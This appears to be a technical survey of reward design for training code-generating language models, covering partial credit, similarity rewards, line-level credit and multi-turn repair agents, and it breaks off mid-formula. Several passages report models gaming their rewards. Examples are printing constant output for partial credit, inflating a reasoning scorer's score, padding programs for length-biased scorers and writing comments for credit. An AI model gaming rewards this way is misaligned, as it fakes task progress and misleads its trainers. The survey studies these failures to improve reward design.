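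Shojaee and colleagues first had a small model fill in the last 25 tokens of Python functions. These functions had no tests, so the outcome term was +1 if the code compiled and −1 if it didn't. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share that exactly matched the original code went from 42.61% to 42.63%. Exact matching misses correct completions that are written differently, so some of the newly compiling functions may also work, but the average similarity to the original code barely changed either.

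On APPS, a 2021 collection of coding problems, the programs were run against tests. A fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters had a pass@1 of 1.30%, which CodeRL raised to 1.71% and PPOCoder to 1.74%. The two systems also used different training algorithms, so the 0.03-point difference between them may have nothing to do with PPOCoder's similarity terms. Shojaee and colleagues tested those terms separately on Java-to-Python translation and found that both helped, but they measured how many translations compiled, which doesn't show whether more were correct.

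### Credit for printing anything

A more recent design, *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), gives much more of the reward for partial progress. On contest-style problems, where a program reads input and prints an answer, about 60% of the models' failures were wrong output. About 25% were programs that printed nothing, often because the model had computed a value but left out the print statement. Sijwali and Saha therefore added a reward step for printing any output.

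| What the program does | CodeRL | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | −1.0 | 0 |
| Parses but crashes | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Prints something but passes no tests | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passes half the tests | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 | 1.0 |

A program that prints 0 and ignores its input gets at least 0.6 on this scale. Suppose a model can either always print a wrong answer or attempt a real solution that passes every test or crashes. With CodeRL's values, the real attempt earns more on average if it succeeds more than 19% of the time. With SecureCodeRL's values, it has to succeed more than half the time. A weak model, which the extra steps are meant to help, may never reach that rate.

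SecureCodeRL bases 60% of its total reward on a functional score and the rest on Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for insecure patterns. In a pilot with 20 problems, Bandit found nothing in any model's programs, so it did not affect the comparison. The starting model was a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 45% of its programs parsed. After reinforcement learning from that model, another model reached only 25%. A third, which continued from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, reached 60%, or three more programs than the starting model, but it had also trained for longer than the others. One of its 20 programs passed at least one test. Sijwali and Saha say their pilot still needs a comparison with a binary reward.

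*Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), a follow-up with 100 problems, compares training the same small model on a binary reward, on partial credit, and on the binary reward followed by partial credit. With the switch, 63% of the model's programs parsed, and it passed at least one test on 9% of the problems. With partial credit from the start, only 27% of its programs parsed. Training with the binary reward alone left the model worse than fine-tuning had.

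The binary reward's failure is unsurprising because the model almost never solves a problem. Why partial credit did so badly from the start is harder to explain, since it directly rewarded code that parsed. The successful order is the reverse of the one that worked for Sun and colleagues on factory puzzles. Passing at least one test is a low standard, because a program that always prints the same answer can sometimes meet it. These results suggest that a small model can learn to write valid code from such a reward, but they provide little evidence about whether it learns to solve problems.

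### Five rewards and four models

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on larger models:

- Format: 1 if the trainer can extract code from the response, otherwise 0.
- Syntax: 1 if the code parses, otherwise 0.
- Static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes and poor style without running the code, divided by 10.
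- Similarity: a weighted average of resemblance to a reference solution in wording (30%) and in syntax-tree structure (70%).
- Execution: the pass-rate reward.

The study therefore compares several kinds of partial credit, and none of its runs used the binary reward.

Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder are autoregressive models, which write text from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes. All four have seven or eight billion parameters and were trained with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems. The table shows each model's average pass@1 across HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

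| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Static checking | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Execution | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Most of these differences are small, and each comes from one training run and one answer per problem. The execution reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5% (five more problems out of 164), but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.7% to 29.1%. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the same model on easier problems with the format reward, which is given for extractable code, it also reached 91.5% on HumanEval. That reward can't teach a model much about solving problems, so a gain of five problems could easily be chance.

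Static checking had the best average on three of the four models, although its lead on Seed-Coder was only 0.1 points. For the autoregressive models, training with static checking took about as long as training with the format and syntax rewards, while running the tests roughly doubled that time. For the diffusion models, the choice of reward made little difference to the training time, because generating the programs was already slow.

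Static checking saved time on the autoregressive models, but it did no better than tests on Seed-Coder and clearly worse on Qwen2.5-Coder. It improved the diffusion models more than tests did, but saved almost no time on them. It's also unclear how much such a reward can improve a model, because Pylint checks the code without reference to the problem, so a tidy program that solves the wrong problem can earn the full reward.

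The syntax reward lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%, a loss of 26 problems. This is unlikely to be chance, because the score also fell to 59.1% and 57.3% when the model trained on easy and medium problems. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that diffusion models are more prone to exploiting a narrow reward. An autoregressive model can respond to a reward by changing the length of its output, but these diffusion models work with a fixed length, which they hypothesize puts the pressure on individual tokens.

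Dream-Coder is also a diffusion model, but its average hardly changed with the syntax reward, which is a reason to doubt that architecture explains the reward's effect. The diffusion models could also write at most 256 tokens, against 2,048 for the autoregressive models, and only the autoregressive models were trained with GRPO's division of rewards by the standard deviation. The experiment can't separate the effects of these settings from those of the architecture.

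Adding rewards together hurt DiffuCoder as well. It scored 47.6% on HumanEval with the format and execution rewards combined, lower than with either reward alone. Introducing the rewards in stages worked better. The trainer starts with the format reward and moves on to syntax, static checking and finally execution, each time waiting until the model's recent average on the current reward passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, DiffuCoder scored 64.6% on HumanEval, compared with 57.3% when all four rewards were applied at once.

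Staging the rewards did not beat the best single reward. DiffuCoder's best staged run averaged 54.0 over the five benchmarks, about the same as the starting model and below the 55.5 it reached with static checking alone. Qwen2.5-Coder's best staged run averaged 72.6, the same as with execution alone. Staging also did not always beat a simple sum of the rewards. With format, syntax and execution, the sum gave Qwen2.5-Coder higher scores than either staged run on three of the five benchmarks.

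### Patches that resemble the human fix

Similarity is a more attractive reward for repairing real software, because running tests requires a working copy of each project and its dependencies. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using public records of code changes on GitHub. The model reads an issue and the relevant files, then writes a patch. A patch in the wrong format gets −1. Any other patch scores from 0 to 1, depending on how closely its text matches the patch that the developers accepted.

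Comparing text can score a wrong fix higher than a correct one. Suppose the accepted patch contains the line `if count >= limit:`. Applied to that line alone, the Python function that Wei and colleagues used gives 0.97 to `if count > limit:`, which is wrong when `count` equals `limit`, and 0.82 to `if not count < limit:`, which is correct. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage a model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

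They also trained a version of the model with a reward of 1 for reproducing the accepted patch exactly and 0 for any other patch in the right format. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and it repaired fewer issues than the version trained with graded similarity. This result favors graded similarity over exact matching, but neither reward involves running tests. Exact matching rejects every correct patch that is worded differently from the accepted one, so it is far stricter than an all-or-nothing reward based on tests, and its failure is not evidence against such a reward.

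Part of the improvement over the original model may come from the formatting penalty. With the right files and one attempt per issue, the original model resolved 5.4% of SWE-bench Verified and the trained model resolved 34.8%. Only 12.2% of the original model's patches were correctly formatted, compared with 95.6% after training. Among correctly formatted patches, the success rate fell from about 44% before training to about 36% after, perhaps because the original model formatted its patches correctly mainly on easier issues.

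But formatting can't explain everything. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on worked examples, and it was equally good at the format but resolved only 29.6% of the issues. The exact-match version also learned the format about as well as the graded one, so the model seems to have learned something about repairing code from the graded similarity reward.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tried to improve on this reward by comparing what patches do rather than how they are written. They asked another language model whether the generated and reference patches were equivalent in meaning, and used the probability of a "yes" as the reward. A patch that changed nothing got 0, so the model couldn't earn credit by returning the original code. They compared this semantic similarity with textual similarity on a 14-billion-parameter model, and also tried setting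 every score below 0.5 to zero.

| Reward | With the correct files | With four files found by a search |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Textual similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Textual similarity, low scores set to 0 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Semantic similarity | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Semantic similarity, low scores set to 0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

(Percentage of issues resolved in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts.)

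Removing the low scores helped slightly with textual similarity but not with semantic similarity. Wang, Lee and colleagues conclude that textual scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while low semantic scores are still useful. This makes sense because two correct patches can have little text in common, so a low textual score mostly reflects accidental overlap. The evidence is thin, however, since removing the low textual scores gained only 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two issues out of 500. The share of issues that the model resolved at least once in four attempts rose by about one point.

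The same team used a strict binary reward for contest problems, which come with tests. It used a similarity reward for software repair because running a separate environment for every patch had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 training issues.

### Weak models and expensive tests

Under group-relative training, credit for parsing has an effect only when some programs in a group parse and others don't. If 45% of a model's programs parse, as with the fine-tuned model in the SecureCodeRL pilot, 99% of groups of eight contain both kinds, but if 99% of programs parse, only 8% of groups do. This is probably why the syntax reward hardly changed Qwen2.5-Coder, which already solved 88% of HumanEval and so must have been writing valid code nearly always.

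As a model improves, its programs all earn the lower steps, and only the rest of the reward distinguishes them. CodeRL's scale then becomes a binary reward. On SecureCodeRL's scale, every program has earned 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed, so group-relative training would treat it as a pass-rate reward, with all the weaknesses of one. For a weak model, CodeRL's pattern of small steps followed by a large one looks like the safer choice. Even small steps carry risk, since one model learned to earn a reward of 0.2 just by producing code that ran.

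Developers have fewer options when a task has no tests, but rewarding similarity to an accepted patch improved software repair in both studies. The semantic version is less likely to penalize a correct fix for being written differently. When tests exist but are slow, developers can sometimes save time without changing the reward. Wang, Lee and colleagues ran the tests for contest problems asynchronously, which cut the average checking time for a batch of programs from 1,172 seconds to 416.

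## Can credit be given to the lines that made a program succeed or fail?

Trainers can give credit to individual lines, and doing so raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 percentage points in the best-controlled experiment. Finding the lines that deserve credit is hard because a test result applies to the whole program. Trainers can record which lines ran or crashed, train a second model to score lines, or have the model that wrote the program locate the mistake from an error message, but any of these methods can point to the wrong line.

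### Lines that crashed and lines that never ran

When a Python program crashes, the interpreter reports the type of error and the line where it happened. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, turned these reports into penalties:

- An error with a clear location, such as an undefined name or an index out of range, puts a penalty of −0.3 on the tokens of that line.
- A timeout or runaway recursion usually reflects the logic of the whole program, so every token gets the −0.3.
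- A wrong indentation or an unclosed triple quote gets no penalty, because it has too many possible causes to locate.

The training update then makes the penalised tokens less likely. RLTF adds this penalty to two rewards for the whole program, one that uses CodeRL's outcome values and one that rises with the pass rate. A correct line in a crashed program is therefore still penalised, though less than the line where it crashed.

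A program can crash on a different line from the one with the mistake. If line 8 fails to update `count` and the program crashes when line 20 divides by it, RLTF penalises line 20. When a program runs to the end but prints a wrong answer, there is no crash to locate a line. About 60% of the failures in Sijwali and Saha's SecureCodeRL experiments were of this kind.

*StepCoder* (2024) instead masks the parts of a program that the tests never ran, so they have no effect on the update, as Fan, Zhang and colleagues explain in *ReCode* (2025). Suppose a program has a separate branch for negative numbers, but all its tests use positive ones. The branch can't have caused a failure, and a pass doesn't show that it's correct, so masking gives it neither blame nor credit. But masking doesn't identify which of the remaining lines is wrong, and in a short program most lines probably run on at least one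 test.

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks to give every token its own reward. A grammar checker flags the exact token that breaks Python's syntax, and a linter (a static checker like Pylint) flags spans of text. Test results aren't tied to a place in the code, so the method divides their reward equally among all the code tokens. In the Python experiment, test results made up 70% of the reward, so most of the reward reached every token without showing which ones made the program pass or fail.

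Dividing the reward equally among tokens also makes the update depend more on early tokens than on late ones, wherever the mistake is, if training scores each token by the undiscounted sum of rewards from that token on. In a 100-token program with a total test reward of R, the first token's score is R and the 90th token's is 0.11R.

Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MBPP from 46.0% to 65.3%. On 80 robot-control tasks, the number of programs with Python errors fell from 77 to 11, and the model solved 14 tasks instead of none. But Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not compare it with a model that received the same reward only at the end of each program, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced much of the improvement. They say the contribution of token-level rewards still needs systematic tests.

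### Searching for the line where a program went wrong

Tests can indirectly locate the mistake in a failed program. The trainer cuts the program off after some line, has the model finish it several times, and tests each completed version. If any version passes every test, the lines before the cut were still usable. Dai, Wu and colleagues used this method to label lines automatically and trained a process reward model on the labels (*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, 2024).

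The trainer uses binary search to find where to cut the program. In a five-line program, it first keeps lines 1 to 3 and samples up to 20 endings. If one passes, it keeps lines 1 to 4 and samples up to 20 more. If all of those fail, lines 1 to 3 get the label +1 and lines 4 and 5 get −1. A 40-line program needs at most six cuts and 120 endings, while checking after every line could take up to 800 endings.

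The labels are noisy because 20 endings are only a sample. If a sound beginning leads to a full pass 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 20 endings fail, and the search then wrongly identifies a correct line as the cause of failure. This happens most on hard problems, where local credit would be most useful.

Whether the line scorer helped depended on which labelled programs it was trained on. Doubao-Lite, an in-house model at ByteDance, scored 28.2% on LiveCodeBench after training with the binary reward alone. The model scored 26.9% when Dai and colleagues added a line scorer trained on all the labelled programs, and 29.8% when they trained the scorer only on failed programs with a usable beginning. Only those programs contain both good and bad lines.

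They also had to stop the model from exploiting the scorer. Adding up the line scores rewards a program for being long, so they divided each score by the number of lines. Comments were another easy source of credit, because they are easier to write than correct code, so they labelled comments 0. The reward for a program then became

R = test result + λ × (average line score)

where the test result is 1 or 0 and the average line score lies between −1 and 1. They set λ to 0.25 for programs that fail and 0.025 for programs that pass. A failed program can therefore earn at most 0.25, while a full pass earns at least 0.975. Unlike PPOCoder's similarity scores, the line scores can't lift a wrong program above a correct one.

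Dai and colleagues also tried the line scorer as the starting point for the critic in PPO, the algorithm they trained with. The critic predicts the expected reward, and the scorer has already learned to make a very similar prediction.

| Use of the line scorer | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (binary reward only) | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Starting point for the critic | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Line rewards | 28.5 | 28.9 |
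| Both | 30.1 | 29.8 |

(Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench in percent, averaged over ten programs per problem.)

Using both raises the scores by 2.6 and 1.6 points, or about 16 and 10 problems out of 612. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain came from the better critic, which, like potential-based shaping, changes the baseline but not the goal. Doubao-Lite gained nothing from the critic alone, so which use matters more differs between the two models.

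Line rewards should help most with long programs, where a single reward for the whole program has to cover many decisions. The results fit this. Models trained with the scorer did better on responses of more than 100 tokens, and about the same or slightly worse on shorter ones. But the scorer made little difference on the hardest problems. On LiveCodeBench's hard category, Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.4% to 1.7% and Doubao-Lite from 1.7% to 1.6%.

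PRL-Coder (Fan et al., 2025) labels lines by mutating and refactoring programs, then checking the altered versions with the compiler and the tests. If a working program fails after one line is changed, that line is the cause. This method needs far fewer runs than sampling 20 endings per cut, but artificial mistakes may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself.

### Dividing one reward among the edits in a patch

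The best-controlled evidence for local credit comes from software repair. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two reward models. One scores a whole patch, and the other divides that score among the patch's edits, each an unbroken run of added or deleted lines.

The second model, the allocator, gives each edit a rating s, and the edit's share of the reward is

share = exp(s / 0.5) / (sum of exp(s / 0.5) over all edits)

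If a patch has two edits rated 1.0 and 0.5, their shares of the patch's score are 73% and 27%. With a patch score of 0.8, the first edit receives 0.58 and the second 0.22. Because the shares always add up to 1, a longer patch can't get more reward just by containing more edits, as a longer program could with the undivided line scores.

The allocator learns from the results of running patches. If a patch passes, every edit in it counts as good. If it fails, the trainer follows the error report back through the chain of function calls and marks the edits on that path as bad. This worked for 62% of the labels from failed patches. For another 27%, the trainer could only mark edits in functions named in the report, and for the remaining 11% it gave every edit the same label.

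All runs in the comparison started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and used the same training data. The models trained only on Python, whereas Defects4J, the benchmark in the last column, contains 835 bugs in Java projects.

| How the trainer divides the patch score | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| Equally among all tokens | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| By block of nearby changes | 39.1 | 21.3 |
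| By statement | 40.3 | 22.1 |
| By run of edited lines | 40.7 | 24.8 |

(Percentage of bugs fixed with one attempt.)

Dividing the score among the edited lines raised the result on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 points, or 12 issues out of 500. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the runs with and without this division using three random seeds, and put the gain between 1.2 and 3.6 points with 95% confidence. Both runs had nearly stopped improving by the end, so the gain is unlikely to be just the early lead that partial credit often produces. Dividing the score equally among tokens did slightly worse than not dividing it, which suggests that making rewards denser has little value by itself.

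Label quality also mattered. Human reviewers agreed with 82% of the labels taken directly from error reports, but with only 64% of the cruder ones. The allocator added 3.6 points on bugs of the kind for which error reports gave a clear location and 1.1 points on the rest. A side effect of the training recipe would probably have produced similar gains in both groups.

The formula is better at assigning credit than blame, though. If a patch scores lower than the critic expected, most of the shortfall can fall on the edits that the allocator rates as most helpful, because they have the largest shares. Reinforcement learning with the whole-patch score alone also raised the model from 23.4% to 38.3%, a far larger gain than the allocator added.

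### Scoring the reasoning before the code

Many models write out their reasoning before they write a program, and a mistake in that reasoning can make the program fail. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to score the reasoning. They had a larger model write a solution plan for each problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher.

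ReCode uses this score only when the program passes every test:

R = format + test result + (test result × reasoning score)

The format term is 1 for a correctly laid out response, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. The reasoning score counts only if the program passes every test, so a failed program earns at most 1 and a correctly formatted full pass earns between 2 and 3. When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score to every program's reward instead, the model soon exploited the reward model, and the score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while results on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Multiplying the score by the pass rate instead of the binary test result also did worse than counting it only for full passes.

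With the condition in place, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% across several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO without the reasoning score. The LiveCodeBench percentages correspond to 46 of 166 problems solved, compared with 39 for GRPO. All seven extra problems were of easy or medium difficulty.

This pattern follows from the formula. When every program in a group passes, a binary reward gives no signal, but ReCode can still favor the programs with better reasoning. When every program fails, ReCode gives no signal either, apart from the format term. It also gives the whole chain of reasoning a single score, so it doesn't show which step was wrong.

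### Turning an error message into credit for tokens

An error message usually contains more information than a reward. It might report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it, whereas the binary reward is just 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the whole message. Their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), works like this:

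1. The model writes a program, and a sandbox runs it.
2. The trainer gives the same model the problem again, together with the error message or a correct program from the same group, if there is one.
3. The model doesn't write a new program. It only recalculates how likely each token of the original program is, now that it has the extra information.
4. The update moves the model's original predictions towards the recalculated ones.

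The advantage of each token is

A(token) = log [P(token, with feedback) / P(token, without feedback)]

where both probabilities also depend on the problem and the text so far. Suppose a token in a faulty loop had a probability of 0.60, and the error message lowers it to 0.15. Its advantage is log 0.25, or about −1.39. If another token has a probability of 0.90 both times, its advantage is 0 and the update leaves it alone. GRPO would have given both tokens the same advantage.

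SDPO needs no trained scorer, and it can learn from a group in which every program fails. Its accuracy depends on whether the model can work out from the message what went wrong. To keep training stable, Hübotter and colleagues let the version of the model that reads the feedback change more slowly than the version in training.

On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs. SDPO's gain over GRPO is larger than any the line scorers produced. But SDPO both gives each token its own credit and uses error messages and failing inputs that GRPO never receives, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

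Part of SDPO's benefit doesn't depend on error messages. Another experiment tested it on science questions and tool use without them, where the only extra information was a successful attempt from the same group. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better after five hours of training in three of the ten combinations of model and task.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from execution feedback when it applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% with feedback on compilation, correctness, speed and errors, and 30.4% with self-distillation from the prompt alone. The version with feedback was worse for all three random seeds, but its scores ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The paper suggests that feedback might help more with smaller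 models or harder tasks. KernelBench also measures speed, which provides a graded signal, so error messages may have added less there than they would on pass-or-fail problems.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues object that methods like SDPO require a lot of computation and work well only with very large models. The LiveCodeBench result is evidence against the second claim, because it was obtained with Qwen3-8B, which is not a very large model, although SDPO's advantage grew with model size. On the computation claim, Hübotter and colleagues measured only a small increase in time per step, since recalculating the probabilities of existing text is much faster than generating new text.

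### One scorer that collapsed and one that beat the tests

Line scorers and reasoning scorers are trained models, so their usefulness depends on whether they stay accurate as the model they score keeps changing. The same is true of reward models that score whole programs. Of two such models, one stayed accurate and the other did not.

AceCoder's 2025 reward model learned from pairs of better and worse programs. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own test-based reward, VeRPO. With one attempt per problem, training was stable, but the average result was about 0.9 points lower than with the binary reward. With up to four attempts, the model being trained stopped improving and then collapsed after about 190 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to misleading scores that the reward model gave to programs unlike any it had learned from.

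*CodeScaler* reports the opposite result with a different reward model. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks after training with each source of reward. Skywork is the general-purpose reward model that CodeScaler's developers started from.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCoder | 33.19 | 38.17 |
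| Tests (binary reward) | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler differs from AceCoder in several ways:

- **Programs:** CodeScaler learned from programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote during an earlier run with the binary reward, so it had already seen the kind of code that a model writes while it improves.
- **Labels:** Only full passes counted as good. AceCoder also accepted programs that passed more than 80% of the tests. When CodeScaler's developers tried a threshold of 70%, the 8B model's average fell from 38.56 to 37.94.
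- **Mismatches:** The developers added pairs in which the bad example was a program for a different problem, so that the scorer couldn't reward good-looking but irrelevant code.
- **Invalid code:** Code that doesn't parse gets a reward of 0, and a formula keeps the reward for all other code above 0.
- **KL penalty:** CodeScaler's developers kept this penalty during training, while Wang and colleagues left it out.

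The training data seems to have mattered more than the check for invalid code. Adding the check and the matching reward formula to Skywork raised the 8B model's LiveCodeBench score from 18.50 to 20.74. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised it further, to 24.80.

The missing KL penalty may have contributed to AceCoder's collapse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the binary reward was stable without it. In a *CodeScaler* experiment with a larger set of 44,000 problems, AceCoder didn't collapse, but the model's performance declined throughout training. That experiment used single attempts, so it doesn't show whether CodeScaler would remain stable in the multi-turn training in which AceCoder failed.

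CodeScaler can beat the tests as a reward even though it was trained on their results and is less accurate. Given one correct and one incorrect program, it scores the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. But it gives different scores to programs that all fail, so it provides a signal where the binary reward gives none. The developers attribute the gain to this denser signal. Part of the gain may also come from the earlier run, since the scorer was trained on Qwen3-8B-Base's successes and failures on the same 24,000 problems.

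The comparison was also short, with each run lasting 250 steps of 128 problems, or about 1.3 passes through the data. In Li and colleagues' pass-rate experiments, an early lead disappeared over a much longer run. The developers extended CodeScaler's own run to 650 steps, and both its scores and the share of correct programs kept rising.

That is good evidence against reward hacking over that period, but the scorer is biased toward longer programs, which a model could exploit. The wrong programs it ranked highest in their groups were on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked highest in other groups. In one case, it gave a score of 3.97 to a correct solution of 278 characters and 7.53 to a wrong one of 661 characters that solved the reverse of the problem.

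## Do long software-engineering tasks need intermediate rewards?

Models can learn long software-engineering tasks without intermediate rewards, but they seem to learn better when credit varies between steps. A model that repairs software may search, edit and run tests for dozens of turns before it receives a reward, and training on that final reward alone still improves it. In two recent experiments, assigning credit to individual steps added another 4 to 5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. One of these experiments used no intermediate reward and calculated each step's credit from final results.

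### One verdict for dozens of actions

On contest problems, each turn produces a complete program, but in a code repository a turn is usually a smaller step, such as searching, reading a file, editing or running a test. In one training run for *SWE-MILE*, attempts to fix an issue took 47 turns on average, and only about four changed any code. With a single reward at the end, every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt discourages the search that found the right file as much as the edit that went wrong.

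The verdict combines two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail until the model fixes the issue, and pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. There are typically ten or even a hundred times as many pass-to-pass tests, which is one reason the raw pass rate is an unreliable guide to patch quality, as *CodeLift* argues.

A more useful graded score is the fail-to-pass fraction, the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch. A patch that repairs seven out of ten scores 0.7, and a patch that changes nothing scores 0. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used this fraction to compare two versions of a harness, the software that decides what a model sees and which tools it can use. On 183 tasks from the FeatureBench benchmark, the better version raised the average fraction from 10.5% to 19.6%, but raised the number of complete solutions only from two to three. The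 fraction measures partial progress that a binary score misses, but a large increase in it does not necessarily mean that the model completes many more tasks.

The fraction also ignores any damage the patch does elsewhere. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) therefore trains with

R = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N) × (share of requested checks that pass)

where each P is 1 if a pass-to-pass test still passes and 0 if it now fails. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks a single old test scores 0. This reward can rank the attempts in a group with no full pass, as long as some of them left the old behavior intact. But each attempt still gets only one number, which doesn't show which of its turns helped.

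### Training on the final result alone

A single reward at the end is enough to teach a model to use feedback over a few turns. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) gave Meta's Llama models up to three attempts at each contest problem. After a failed attempt, the model saw the results of the problem's public tests. At the end, it received +1 if its last program passed all the public and private tests and −1 otherwise. The only other task signal was a penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code, added because models in early experiments could drift into writing invalid code before the final turn.

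| Llama 3.1 70B | Three independent programs | Three turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Trained on single attempts | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Trained on three turns | 30.3 | 40.1 |

(Percentage of CodeContests test problems solved, with three programs per problem.)

Before training, the model in Gehring and colleagues' experiments hardly benefited from seeing its test results and often repeated the same program. After training on three turns, feedback raised its score by almost ten points. When they replaced this feedback with feedback from an unrelated problem, the model repaired fewer programs, so it had learned to use the test results and not just to try again. However, three turns is a short task, and the method already did some credit assignment between turns because its critic gave each response its own advantage. They leave for future work tasks that a model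 has to break into parts.

Song and colleagues applied a binary reward to attempts of up to 150 turns. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, text or time before the model submitted a patch, and each got a reward of 0. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. When the researchers tested the code from these unsubmitted attempts, they found that 24.3% of the attempts had fixed the issue. The model had kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting.

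Their remedy was to submit the current code automatically at the limit and give it a reward of 0.5 if it passed every test. Suppose one attempt in a group of four succeeds in time, one has correct code but hits the limit before submitting it, and two fail. Under the original reward, the attempt that hit the limit has an advantage of −0.33, so training discourages a correct fix. With the remedy, its advantage is +0.17, while the attempt that finished in time has +0.83.

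The half reward goes only to patches that pass every test, so it corrects a wrong verdict rather than giving partial credit. Song and colleagues also tried leaving cut-off attempts out of the update, as the developers of another agent, DeepSWE, had recommended, but training collapsed again. With the half reward, training stayed stable, and reinforcement learning raised a four-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

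### Is a correct program always one step away?

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that credit assignment across turns is unnecessary when a model writes a complete program on every turn. Whether a program is correct depends on the problem, not on earlier attempts. An ideal model could therefore write a correct program on any turn, whatever it wrote before, and a bad turn costs only that turn. They call this one-step recoverability. In symbols, the shortfall of program y on problem x is

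A*(x, y) = R(x, y) − (highest reward that any program could get on x)

which is 0 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one.

μCode replaces reinforcement learning with imitation, because a model can still write a correct program after any number of failed attempts. It trains a second model to score programs, picks the highest-scoring program collected for each problem, and fine-tunes the first model to write that program after any history of failed attempts. If the imitation goes wrong at a rate of ε per turn, the performance loss over T turns grows in proportion to εT. In tasks where mistakes are hard to undo, it grows in proportion to εT² in the worst case.

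Jain and colleagues compared μCode with fine-tuning on whole successful attempts. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, μCode did better on MBPP (62.3% against 57.7%) but worse on HumanEval (57.9% against 59.8%). *COBALT* makes the same assumption as μCode in its multi-turn training.

The argument's weakness is that it concerns an ideal model. A real model may need to see a test fail before it can write the right program, as the RLEF results suggest. A wrong first program can therefore be useful, but a score for that turn alone doesn't reflect that usefulness.

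In a repository, the argument fails at an earlier step, because the value of an action no longer equals its immediate reward. Opening a file doesn't make any test pass, but the model may need to open it to fix the issue. The shortfall still can't exceed 1, but that is true of any task with a single final reward of 0 or 1, so it doesn't justify scoring turns separately. A bad edit also stays in the code until the model undoes it, and every action uses up part of the limit on turns and text. The argument would apply again if each "turn" were a whole attempt at the issue, starting from a clean copy of the code.

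### Credit for finding files and repairing tests

*SWE-MILE* scores the steps within an attempt by measuring two kinds of progress. The first is navigation. Each relevant file gets 0.2 when its path appears in the model's search results and 1 when the model has read its contents. The navigation potential is the average of these scores over all relevant files. The developers take the list of relevant files from dataset annotations or from the files that the human fix changed. A file's score never falls, so reading it again earns nothing.

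The second is verification, which the trainer measures after every edit:

Φ(verification) = p − 0.1 × (1 if any old test now fails, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × b

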